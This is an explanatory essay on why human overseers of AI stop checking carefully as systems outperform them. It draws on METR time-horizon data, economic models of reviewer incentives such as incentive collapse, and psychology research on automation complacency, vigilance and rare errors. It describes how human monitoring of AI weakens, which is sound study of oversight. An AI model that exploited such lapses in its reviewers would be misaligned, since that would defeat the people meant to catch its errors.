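# Why people stop overseeing AI systems that outperform them, and how to keep the role worth doing

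## What human overseers of AI do and how the role can fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making people responsible for checking, approving, correcting or governing what an AI system does. Organisations adopt it to limit the harm a faulty system can do, and sometimes because a law such as the European Union's AI Act requires it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Someone monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. An oversight role is any post or duty of this kind, and an overseer is whoever holds it. A reviewer is an overseer who judges individual outputs or actions.

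Suppose a radiologist checks a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability, and the radiologist confirms or corrects the finding. If the tool is right on 99 scans in 100 and the radiologist reads 100 scans a day, then on an average day one scan needs correcting and the other 99 checks change nothing. Officially, the radiologist is there to catch that one error, but because nobody knows which scan contains it, the radiologist has to read all 100 as if each might. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, predicts that after the hundredth scan such a person will drift from evaluating the image to confirming the machine's finding.

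### Three kinds of oversight role

Some overseers approve single actions. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little direction, pauses before a step such as deleting a file and prompts its user for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user who wants the task finished also has to stop it going wrong.

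Others review finished work, as the radiologist does. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science a small version of this job. A language model had graded 41 student answers to each of two exercises, and the experts had 20 minutes to check the points it had awarded, or just under 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told the experts that university examination rules required a human check. Many participants started checking every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

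People who govern an organisation's use of AI seldom look at single outputs. In a hospital, this might be a safety officer who watches for drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs), or a compliance officer who orders a model's retraining in response to patients' reports. In a company, the role extends up to the directors. Gaube and colleagues call this work "systemic" and "compliance" oversight, and class the radiologist's corrections as "real-time" oversight. People who govern rely on information from those below them, so if reviewers stop looking for errors, the error figures will look excellent even when the AI is making mistakes.

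### The capability gap

The capability gap is the amount by which an AI system outperforms its overseer at the task under oversight. It can be negative, and until recently it usually was. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. The World Economic Forum article puts the best GPT-4 result at 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model's score at about 94% in 2026. So an expert checking such answers would have led the system by 26 points in 2023 and would now trail it by 29. (An exam is not a job, and the article concedes that the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

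The volume of material to check also wears overseers down. Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents produce plans, intermediate results and records of their steps faster than anyone can read them. This would exhaust even an overseer who was better than the agent at every step. The graders who had 15 seconds per answer faced the same problem, whether or not the model graded better than they did.

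Poor output quality is a separate problem from volume and the capability gap. Mitchell and colleagues quote an account in which users must "babysit the outputs, catch the occasional hallucination" (content the system invents and presents as fact). A better model resolves this complaint while widening the capability gap, so complaints about sloppy AI output are weak evidence that people mind working under a machine that outperforms them. Extra staff or a smaller sample would reduce the volume without changing the gap.

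The best measurements of how fast AI systems are improving come from software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

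METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A reviewer may therefore receive in one day what would have taken a skilled person more than three. The model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon and is far more reliable on much shorter ones. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer can't tell from the average which tasks need the closest checking.

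The trend looks solid. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond software. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard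 for employees. Many overseers have already fallen behind models on coding problems with automatic checks, or soon will, but they are still ahead on some work that requires judgement.

The problem of having people check systems that outperform them is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think the operator unreliable automate what they can, then leave the same operator to do whatever they could not automate and to monitor the machine. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over in an emergency requires skills that fade without practice. And because the computer was installed to decide faster and take more into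 account, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, the operator has no sound basis for knowing which ones to accept.

That is an argument based on earlier studies of control rooms and attention, and "impossible" may be too strong, since people can often see that a result is absurd without being able to produce a better one. Her operators also had an easier task than today's overseers in one respect. Their computers followed rules that an engineer had written down, whereas a language model's report or program often has no single correct answer to check it against.

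### Exit, disengagement and deference

Exit means leaving an oversight role, declining to take it, or switching off the checking step. A programmer who tires of permission prompts and sets a coding agent to run without them has exited, even though they keep the same job. Bainbridge mentions in one sentence an unnamed automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators stopped monitoring by running the process themselves. She took this to show how much skill matters to people, and it is not evidence that the operators stopped because the machine outperformed them.

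An overseer can also disengage, staying in the role but putting in too little effort to catch errors. A classic way to hold operators' attention on steady instruments was to make them keep a log. But as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so an operator can complete the log without checking anything.

Deference is accepting the system's answer over one's own judgement, whether or not that is justified. For example, the radiologist sees what looks like a harmless smudge, the tool gives a high probability of bleeding, and the radiologist reports bleeding. This may well be the right decision. Suppose the tool is still right on 99% of scans, the radiologist alone would be right on 95%, and they make their mistakes independently. Over 10,000 scans, they will disagree about whether there is bleeding on 590. The tool will be right in 495 of those cases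 and the radiologist in 95.

A radiologist who overrides the tool at every disagreement removes 95 errors and adds 495. Always deferring leaves the tool's own 100 errors. Overriding only in the 95 cases where the tool alone is wrong would leave 5 errors, on the scans that both get wrong. So overriding helps only when the radiologist has a reason to think a disagreement is unusual, such as a fact about the patient that the tool never received or a type of scanner it handles badly. Otherwise, deferring is the better policy, provided the tool is still 99% accurate on the scans now coming in. Gaube and colleagues count the risks that human intervention introduces alongside those of the AI, and ask for "appropriate reliance", which means intervening when outputs are wrong and leaving sound ones alone.

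Research on automation has two terms for how people come to miss a machine's errors. Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable machine less than the task requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, a radiologist might skim past a bleed that an AI tool failed to mark. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the tool marked it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard wording for this bias, the use of the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

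Automation bias and justified deference can both lead a radiologist to sign the same report. The difference is whether the radiologist looked at the scan and had grounds for deferring to the AI. The share of AI outputs a reviewer accepts is therefore a poor measure of how well the reviewer is working, because when a tool is right 99% of the time, an excellent reviewer and one who checks nothing will both accept nearly everything.

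### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. They derive these conditions through philosophical analysis, starting from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. Overseers lack this power if the stop button does not work or if colleagues routinely ignore their objections. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not perfectly, to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. A person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks self-control in this sense, because the job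 is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means actually wanting to reduce the risks. Someone who cannot be bothered lacks them, and so does someone who uses the post to do harm.

When an overseer resigns, nobody is left to meet the conditions for oversight. When a programmer turns off the permission prompts, they lose causal power first, because the agent can delete a file before anyone has a chance to object.

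Unjustified deference is mostly a failure of epistemic access, which the capability gap directly worsens, because the further ahead the system is, the fewer of its errors the overseer can recognise. Such deference can also come from the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system, and who may let an output stand because they expect to have no good explanation for changing it. Justified deference need not break any condition, as long as the overseer would still recognise the cases that call for stepping in.

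Sterz and colleagues also require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. By that standard, a radiologist who had no means of recognising an error is not to blame for missing it, even if they signed the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

Disengagement is harder to classify. When a machine has worked well for a long time and skipping checks has had no bad consequences, people can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues allow that this could be a loss of self-control or a change in intentions, and the remedy depends on which it is. Better pay or a penalty might persuade a reviewer who could check carefully but has decided not to, but it would do little for one who can no longer concentrate, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit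 applies even to highly motivated people.

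## Why careful checking stops paying as errors become rare

Some reviewers could check carefully but decide it is not worth the effort. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a firm, hires an agent, such as a reviewer, but cannot see how hard the agent works, so it pays for something it can see. In oversight work, that is usually whether the final output is right. But when an AI system is nearly always right, the final output will be too, whether or not anyone checked it.

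### A model of the reviewer's choice

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model how much effort a reviewer puts into checking an AI's work. The AI gets an item wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, from 0 (submitting the AI's output unchanged) to 1 (checking as thoroughly as possible). This effort has a cost c(e), which rises at an increasing rate. If the AI has made a mistake, the reviewer finds and corrects it with probability q(e), which grows with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, which happens with probability p(1 − q(e)).

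The algebra is easy in a version that Yin and colleagues use for illustration, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. Suppose the firm pays R for each correct output. The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is then

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e. The reviewer does best to keep adding effort until the two are equal, which gives

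e = pR

up to the maximum of 1. If the AI becomes ten times more accurate and the pay stays the same, effort falls to a tenth.

Suppose the firm wants an effort of 0.8, enough to catch 80% of the AI's errors:

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output needed for effort of 0.8 | Effort if pay stays at 8 | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs at effort 0.8 | Pay per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
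| 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 80 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.08 | 8 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 999,800 |

Checking at this level costs the reviewer 0.32 per output in every row. The firm pays far more than that because it pays for every correct output, and nearly all were correct before the reviewer looked. Each tenfold fall in the error rate multiplies the pay per output by ten and leaves a tenth as many errors to catch, so pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold.

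Yin and colleagues prove that this problem, which they call incentive collapse, arises under any scheme in which pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, not just under the simple formulas. They assume a reviewer who cares only about average earnings. To keep that reviewer's effort above a given level, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the level.

Even a steep bonus for near-perfect accuracy would not stop the required pay from growing without limit as errors become rare. Their other theorem covers every rule in which pay depends only on chance and on which outputs were correct, and never falls when more of them are correct. Under any such rule, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p) for a reviewer who values money in proportion to its amount. (The bound is higher for a reviewer who values each extra pound less than the last.) This bound grows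 much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

Random spot checks are accuracy-based schemes too. Suppose the firm inspects 5% of outputs and pays only for the inspected ones that are correct. Effort now raises the reviewer's pay only when the AI has made an error and the firm inspects that item, so e = 0.05pR. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would have to pay 1,600 for each inspected output, which averages out to the same 80 per output as before. Errors are as rare in a random sample as in the full set of outputs. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 outputs and the firm inspects 50, a reviewer who checked nothing has a 95% chance that the firm finds no errors, compared with 99% for a reviewer whose effort is 0.8. Comparing reviewers with each other doesn't solve this either, because two people who both submit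 the AI's answer will agree. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which works by making mistakes more common in what the reviewer sees.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

Reviewers have more at stake than their pay. A radiologist who misses a bleed may face a lawsuit, a damaged reputation and the knowledge that a patient came to harm. Let L be the reviewer's personal loss from each missed error. The payoff becomes R(1 − p + pe) − Lp(1 − e) − e²/2, and the best effort is

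e = p(R + L)

A loss for missing an error therefore has the same effect on effort as a reward for a correct output. A reviewer with a total stake of 8 puts in effort of 0.8 when the AI is wrong once in ten times, and 0.008 when it is wrong once in a thousand. To keep effort the same, the stake must grow tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer. Better AI does not by itself raise a reviewer's salary, legal liability or sense of responsibility by that much.

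A larger penalty need not cost the reviewer more on average if errors are rarer. With L at 800 and an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer working at 0.8 misses one error in every 5,000 outputs, for an average loss of 0.16 per output. The average loss is the same with L at 8 and an error rate of 10%. But a single miss at the higher penalty costs the reviewer 800, as much as carefully checking 2,500 outputs, and few employers could impose a fine that large. Yin and colleagues rule fines out by assuming that pay is never negative.

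A firm could get a similar effect by paying only for batches with no errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could offer 977 for each batch of 1,000 outputs, paid only if all 1,000 are right. The effort level that is best for the reviewer is again 0.8, and the firm pays about 800 per batch on average instead of 800 per output. The theorem with the logarithm still holds, because its proof assumes that the firm keeps the same pay rule at every error rate, and here the batch has to grow as errors get rarer. So incentive collapse is less absolute than the phrase "any accuracy-based payment" suggests.

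The batch scheme would be hard to run, though. The firm would need to know whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and in most oversight work it learns this late or never. A reviewer who worked at exactly the level the firm wanted would also still lose the whole payment in 18% of batches.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that full effort finds every error. If an AI is so far ahead of its reviewer that full effort would find only half of its errors, the reviewer's best level of effort halves to p(R + L)/2. The firm would have to double the stake to restore an effort of 0.8, and would then catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%.

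### How firms are likely to respond

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, had found the 1/p pattern in 2025 for a narrower class of payments. They named it the human-AI contracting paradox, because a firm may rationally refuse to pay for the arrangement that would produce the best results. With the numbers above and an error rate of 1%, each error caught takes 40 in effort from the reviewer and 9,980 in pay from the firm. An error that would do 1,000 of damage is well worth the effort of catching, but a firm that pays per correct output won't pay to have it caught.

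Bastani and Cachon predict three responses, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online business journal. Firms may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Firms also gain when an AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of items, but all the errors fall in an easily recognised tenth of them, such as scans from one old machine. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so the firm can pay 8 for each correct output there and nothing for the rest. Its average cost drops from about 80 per output to about 0.8, and it catches just as many errors. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to the AI as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work. METR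 found that a model's failures cluster on particular tasks, which is encouraging if reviewers can learn which tasks those are.

A firm can also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who produces a good result for certain with high effort and with probability q with low effort. If the firm pays only for good results, then to get high effort it must pay a wage of at least the extra cost of that effort divided by (1 − q). With an extra cost of 1, the minimum wage is 10 when careless work succeeds 90% of the time and 100 when it succeeds 99%. The paper mostly studies a different effect of AI, which makes acceptable work easier and so widens the gap in effort between careless and careful work, but it notes that raising q would have much the same result. Either way, the firm may replace a well-paid, careful job with a badly paid, careless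 one, even when the careful job would create more total value.

### Why a firm might hold back its AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows when it makes sense to deliberately choose a worse AI system. In its model, a principal wants the best of several projects. An AI identifies that project with probability E, and an employee identifies the one they prefer with probability e, equal to their effort. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the return on effort is proportional to 1 − E.

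In their worked example, with the same quadratic cost as above, effort is exactly 1 − E. If the principal and the employee want the same project, and it is worth B, the expected value is B(E + (1 − E)²). This equals B with either no AI or a perfect one, but 0.75B with an AI that succeeds half the time and 0.91B with one that succeeds 90% of the time. In this case, the principal is worse off with any imperfect AI than with none.

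The example overstates how well people perform, since an employee without AI finds the best project every time. Athey and colleagues also show that a principal always prefers a better AI if effort responds weakly enough to the AI's quality, or if the employee's preferences are far enough from the principal's. An employee with the final say works harder, because they can choose the project they prefer. Where effort is very sensitive, the principal may go further and use what the researchers call "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid ending up with the AI's choice.

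The reviewer model has a similar middle range where better AI makes things worse. With pay fixed at 8, an AI that errs 10% of the time leaves 2% of final outputs wrong after review. If the AI's error rate falls to 6.25%, reviewers check so much less that 3.1% of final outputs are wrong. If it falls to 1%, reviewers almost stop checking, but only 0.9% are wrong. A firm that cares only about average accuracy should therefore hold back a mediocre AI but not an excellent one. Holding back an excellent one makes sense only if the few remaining errors are so damaging that somebody has to look for them.

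### When checking stops altogether

In the simple model, the reviewer checks less as errors become rarer but never stops entirely, because the first moments of checking take almost no effort. In practice, even a glance takes some effort, since the reviewer has to open the file and recall the case. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, then how much effort to put into verifying the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. As in the simple model, the benefit of verifying depends on the AI's error rate multiplied by what the worker gains from success and loses from failure. If that benefit is too small to justify the first bit of checking, the worker checks nothing.

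Huang and colleagues' illustrative values give the verification effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a worker who is right 75% of the time unaided, works at middling speed and is fairly weak at spotting AI errors. The effort is 0.49 when the AI is 65% accurate, 0.33 at 70%, 0.16 at 75% and exactly zero from about 79% upwards.

The decision to delegate changes more abruptly. A faster worker who is very poor at spotting errors does every task by hand when the AI is 65% accurate, and gets 75% of them right. When the AI improves to 67%, the same worker hands over every task without checking any, and the success rate drops to 67%. The worker is better off because they save effort, but the institution gets worse work even though the AI has improved. Workers who are good at spotting errors switch from manual work to delegating and checking, and the institution usually gains. Huang and colleagues suggest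 that such abrupt switches explain why accountability can fail suddenly. They show how to estimate the model's quantities from radiologists' records, but they do not test whether real workers switch this abruptly.

### Testing the theory

These models assume that people weigh effort against reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of calculation for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. If the person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the person still does better to accept the AI's answer when the effort of working it out outweighs a tenth of what is at stake.

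They then gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. Participants with a flat reward for correct answers accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the image themselves 50.5% of the time. For two other groups, the researchers moved part of the reward into a bonus for correct answers that participants had worked out themselves. The acceptance rate was 13.0% when the bonus applied to every image and 19.9% when it applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence.

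So people do respond to incentives, but some of the change was fake, because many participants chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. With the bonus on every image, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. With the targeted bonus, it rose to 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether effort falls as errors become rare.

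Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the AI's accuracy in an experiment with recruiters. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a plain-language account of the work by Athey and colleagues, had suggested that human resources managers with AI might put less effort into finding outstanding candidates. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform for an hour and paid them their usual rates, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each used 44 CVs to decide whom to interview for a job that required strong mathematics. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a known right answer.

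Dell’Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four CVs unaided and eight with the AI, with feedback after each. The remaining 32 counted. After Dell’Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. The table gives the results after statistical adjustment for the recruiters' characteristics:

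| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate because they put in less effort. The evidence that they were less accurate is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the group with the 75% AI gained 0.29 points over working without AI and the group with the 85% AI gained 0.08, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

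The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent 11 seconds longer on each CV with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, although they did not open significantly more sections of the CV. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those working alone. Most of the difference therefore came from the 75% AI slowing recruiters down, perhaps because they were trying to reconcile its advice with their own view.

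The formula e = pR closely predicts how much recruiters' time per CV fell between two error-prone AIs, but it badly underestimates the time they spent when errors were rare. Reducing the AI's error rate from 25% to 15% should cut effort by 40%, and time per CV fell by 38%. Recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time should have spent about one second on each CV, but they spent 18.8 seconds.

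The recruiters with the 85% AI would have scored about 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They scored 74%, so they must have overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones, and too much trust doesn't explain their poor result. The experiment is weaker evidence that a good tool makes people inattentive than that people spend longer checking a visibly unreliable one. It also provides little evidence about rare errors, since neither of the imperfect AIs had an error rate near 1%.

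### Pride and duty

These models leave out professional pride. Many overseers would be ashamed to sign off on work they had not read, whatever the pay. Whether that keeps them checking depends on what they take pride in.

A radiologist who cares about patients getting the right diagnosis finds it painful to miss a bleed, and that pain is part of L. It motivates checking only in proportion to the chance that there is an error to miss, so it weakens as the AI improves, just as the fear of a lawsuit does. The people in the models of Athey and colleagues and of Dell'Acqua already have motives like this. They earn no bonus and value a good outcome or a correct decision, but they still put in less effort as the AI gets better.

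But a radiologist may also feel bound to read every scan properly, and so value checking for its own sake. If that value is d for each unit of effort, the best effort becomes e = p(R + L) + d, which falls to d instead of zero as errors disappear. Intrinsic motivation plays a similar role in Fahn and colleagues' model, where it is one source of the minimum effort that a worker supplies without further incentives. If a profession could keep d at 0.8, the firm would not need incentive pay.

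Knowledge at Wharton states that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements. The behavior of the recruiters with the near-perfect AI suggests otherwise. They had almost nothing to gain by reading the CVs, yet they spent nearly as long on each one and opened as many sections as recruiters who had no AI. A sense of duty would explain that, but so would working by the hour for a client who had mentioned possible further work. Opening a section also does not prove that a recruiter read it.

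Duty may not stay constant either. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and others in which working with AI improved people's performance but could also undermine their intrinsic motivation. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI spent about 19.8 seconds per CV in the first half of the scored CVs and 17.9 in the second, while those without AI stayed at about 20. That difference could be due to chance, and an hour's work is a poor guide to how people behave after months of finding no errors.

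## How attention fades when a machine is usually right

Even a reviewer who feels obliged to check every item can miss errors, because people only partly control their attention. Psychologists have studied these lapses since the 1940s, mostly in people watching dials, flight displays and X-rays.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a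 high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants were catching substantially fewer of the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. For some participants that constant reliability was low, so consistency seems to have mattered at least as much as accuracy.

When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. So they were able to recognise the failures, but missed them when other tasks drew their attention away. Failures were much rarer in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), where the automation failed only once in a session. Again, people with other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to monitor. A programmer who writes code in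 one window while an AI agent works in another is in the harder of these two situations.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. It found that both experts and novices became complacent, and that simple practice did not overcome this. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The bias led people to overlook problems the machine had missed and to accept its false alarms.

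Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, how closely someone checks a machine depends on the person, the situation and the machine, which influence each other over time. This would explain why telling people to be careful does so little, since it doesn't change the other work competing for their attention or the machine's record of reliability.

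*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation takes on more of a task, people's workload falls and routine performance improves. But people know less about what is going on, and they do worse when the automation fails and they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

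Researchers in this field rarely repeat each other's experiments. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) examined 550 studies from one of the field's main journals and found that under 9% named replication as an aim. About three-quarters of the replications shared at least one author with the original study. The evidence that people become complacent therefore rests more on many loosely similar experiments than on exact repeats of the 1993 experiment.

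### When looking less often is the right policy

Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, they argue that the word blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Someone with several things to watch ought to look less often at the reliable ones, and will then sometimes miss a failure. Researchers who infer complacency from the miss alone are reasoning in a circle.

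A simple calculation shows the force of this. Suppose a gauge occasionally goes wrong and stays wrong until the operator looks at it. Each look costs s in time taken from other work, failures arrive at a rate of λ per minute, and each failure costs k for every minute it goes unnoticed. An operator who looks every T minutes pays s/T per minute for looking. A failure waits T/2 minutes on average for the next look, so delays cost λkT/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

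T = √(2s/(λk))

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so an operator who was right to check every minute should now check every ten minutes. An experimenter who allows five minutes for reporting a failure would then record about half the failures as missed, even though the operator is checking at the best interval.

This applies the reasoning of the economic models of effort to single glances. It implies that researchers should compare how often people look with how often they ought to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the calculation above, the best strategy there was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, participants with constant, highly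 reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so, so it apparently doesn't explain why they fell short of the ideal.

People do adjust their glances roughly as the theory recommends. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), which repeated a classic experiment by Senders on watching dials, found that people's attention depends on how fast a dial changes, but also on how much it stands out, which may be unrelated to its importance.

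Moray and Inagaki's objection changes who is responsible for a miss more than it changes the outcome. If a hospital wants every scan read closely but gives the radiologist so much other work that it makes sense to skim, the hospital has designed the job badly, but the patients whose bleeds go unnoticed are no better off.

### Long watches

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, even without a competing task. This is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like pointer move in steps and reported the occasional double step. Detection had clearly declined after the first half hour, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention comes from this work.

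Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, likewise conclude that motivation often cannot override the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it.

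Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one. Experiments in the 1960s supported each explanation. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop attending altogether for stretches of the watch. These lapses are hard to detect in the data because a daydreaming observer reports neither real signals nor false ones, so the statistics look like some mixture of the other two explanations.

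Mackworth found a decrement, yet the people in the 1993 experiment who only had to monitor did very well for half an hour. One likely reason for the difference is that Mackworth's signals were brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one for good.

### Rare errors

If an AI is wrong on 5% of items, a reviewer who checks 200 items a day will encounter ten errors a day on average. If the error rate is 0.1%, the reviewer will encounter about one error a week, or one in every 1,000 items.

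People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can search for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 by asking people to search for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), later studies found the effect in airport screeners and in drivers looking for hazards.

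The most relevant test for oversight took place in a working hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six.

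Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Radiologists who know they are being tested may search more actively for cancers, and the false alarm rate was somewhat higher in the test session (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. But the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and they missed more cancers there.

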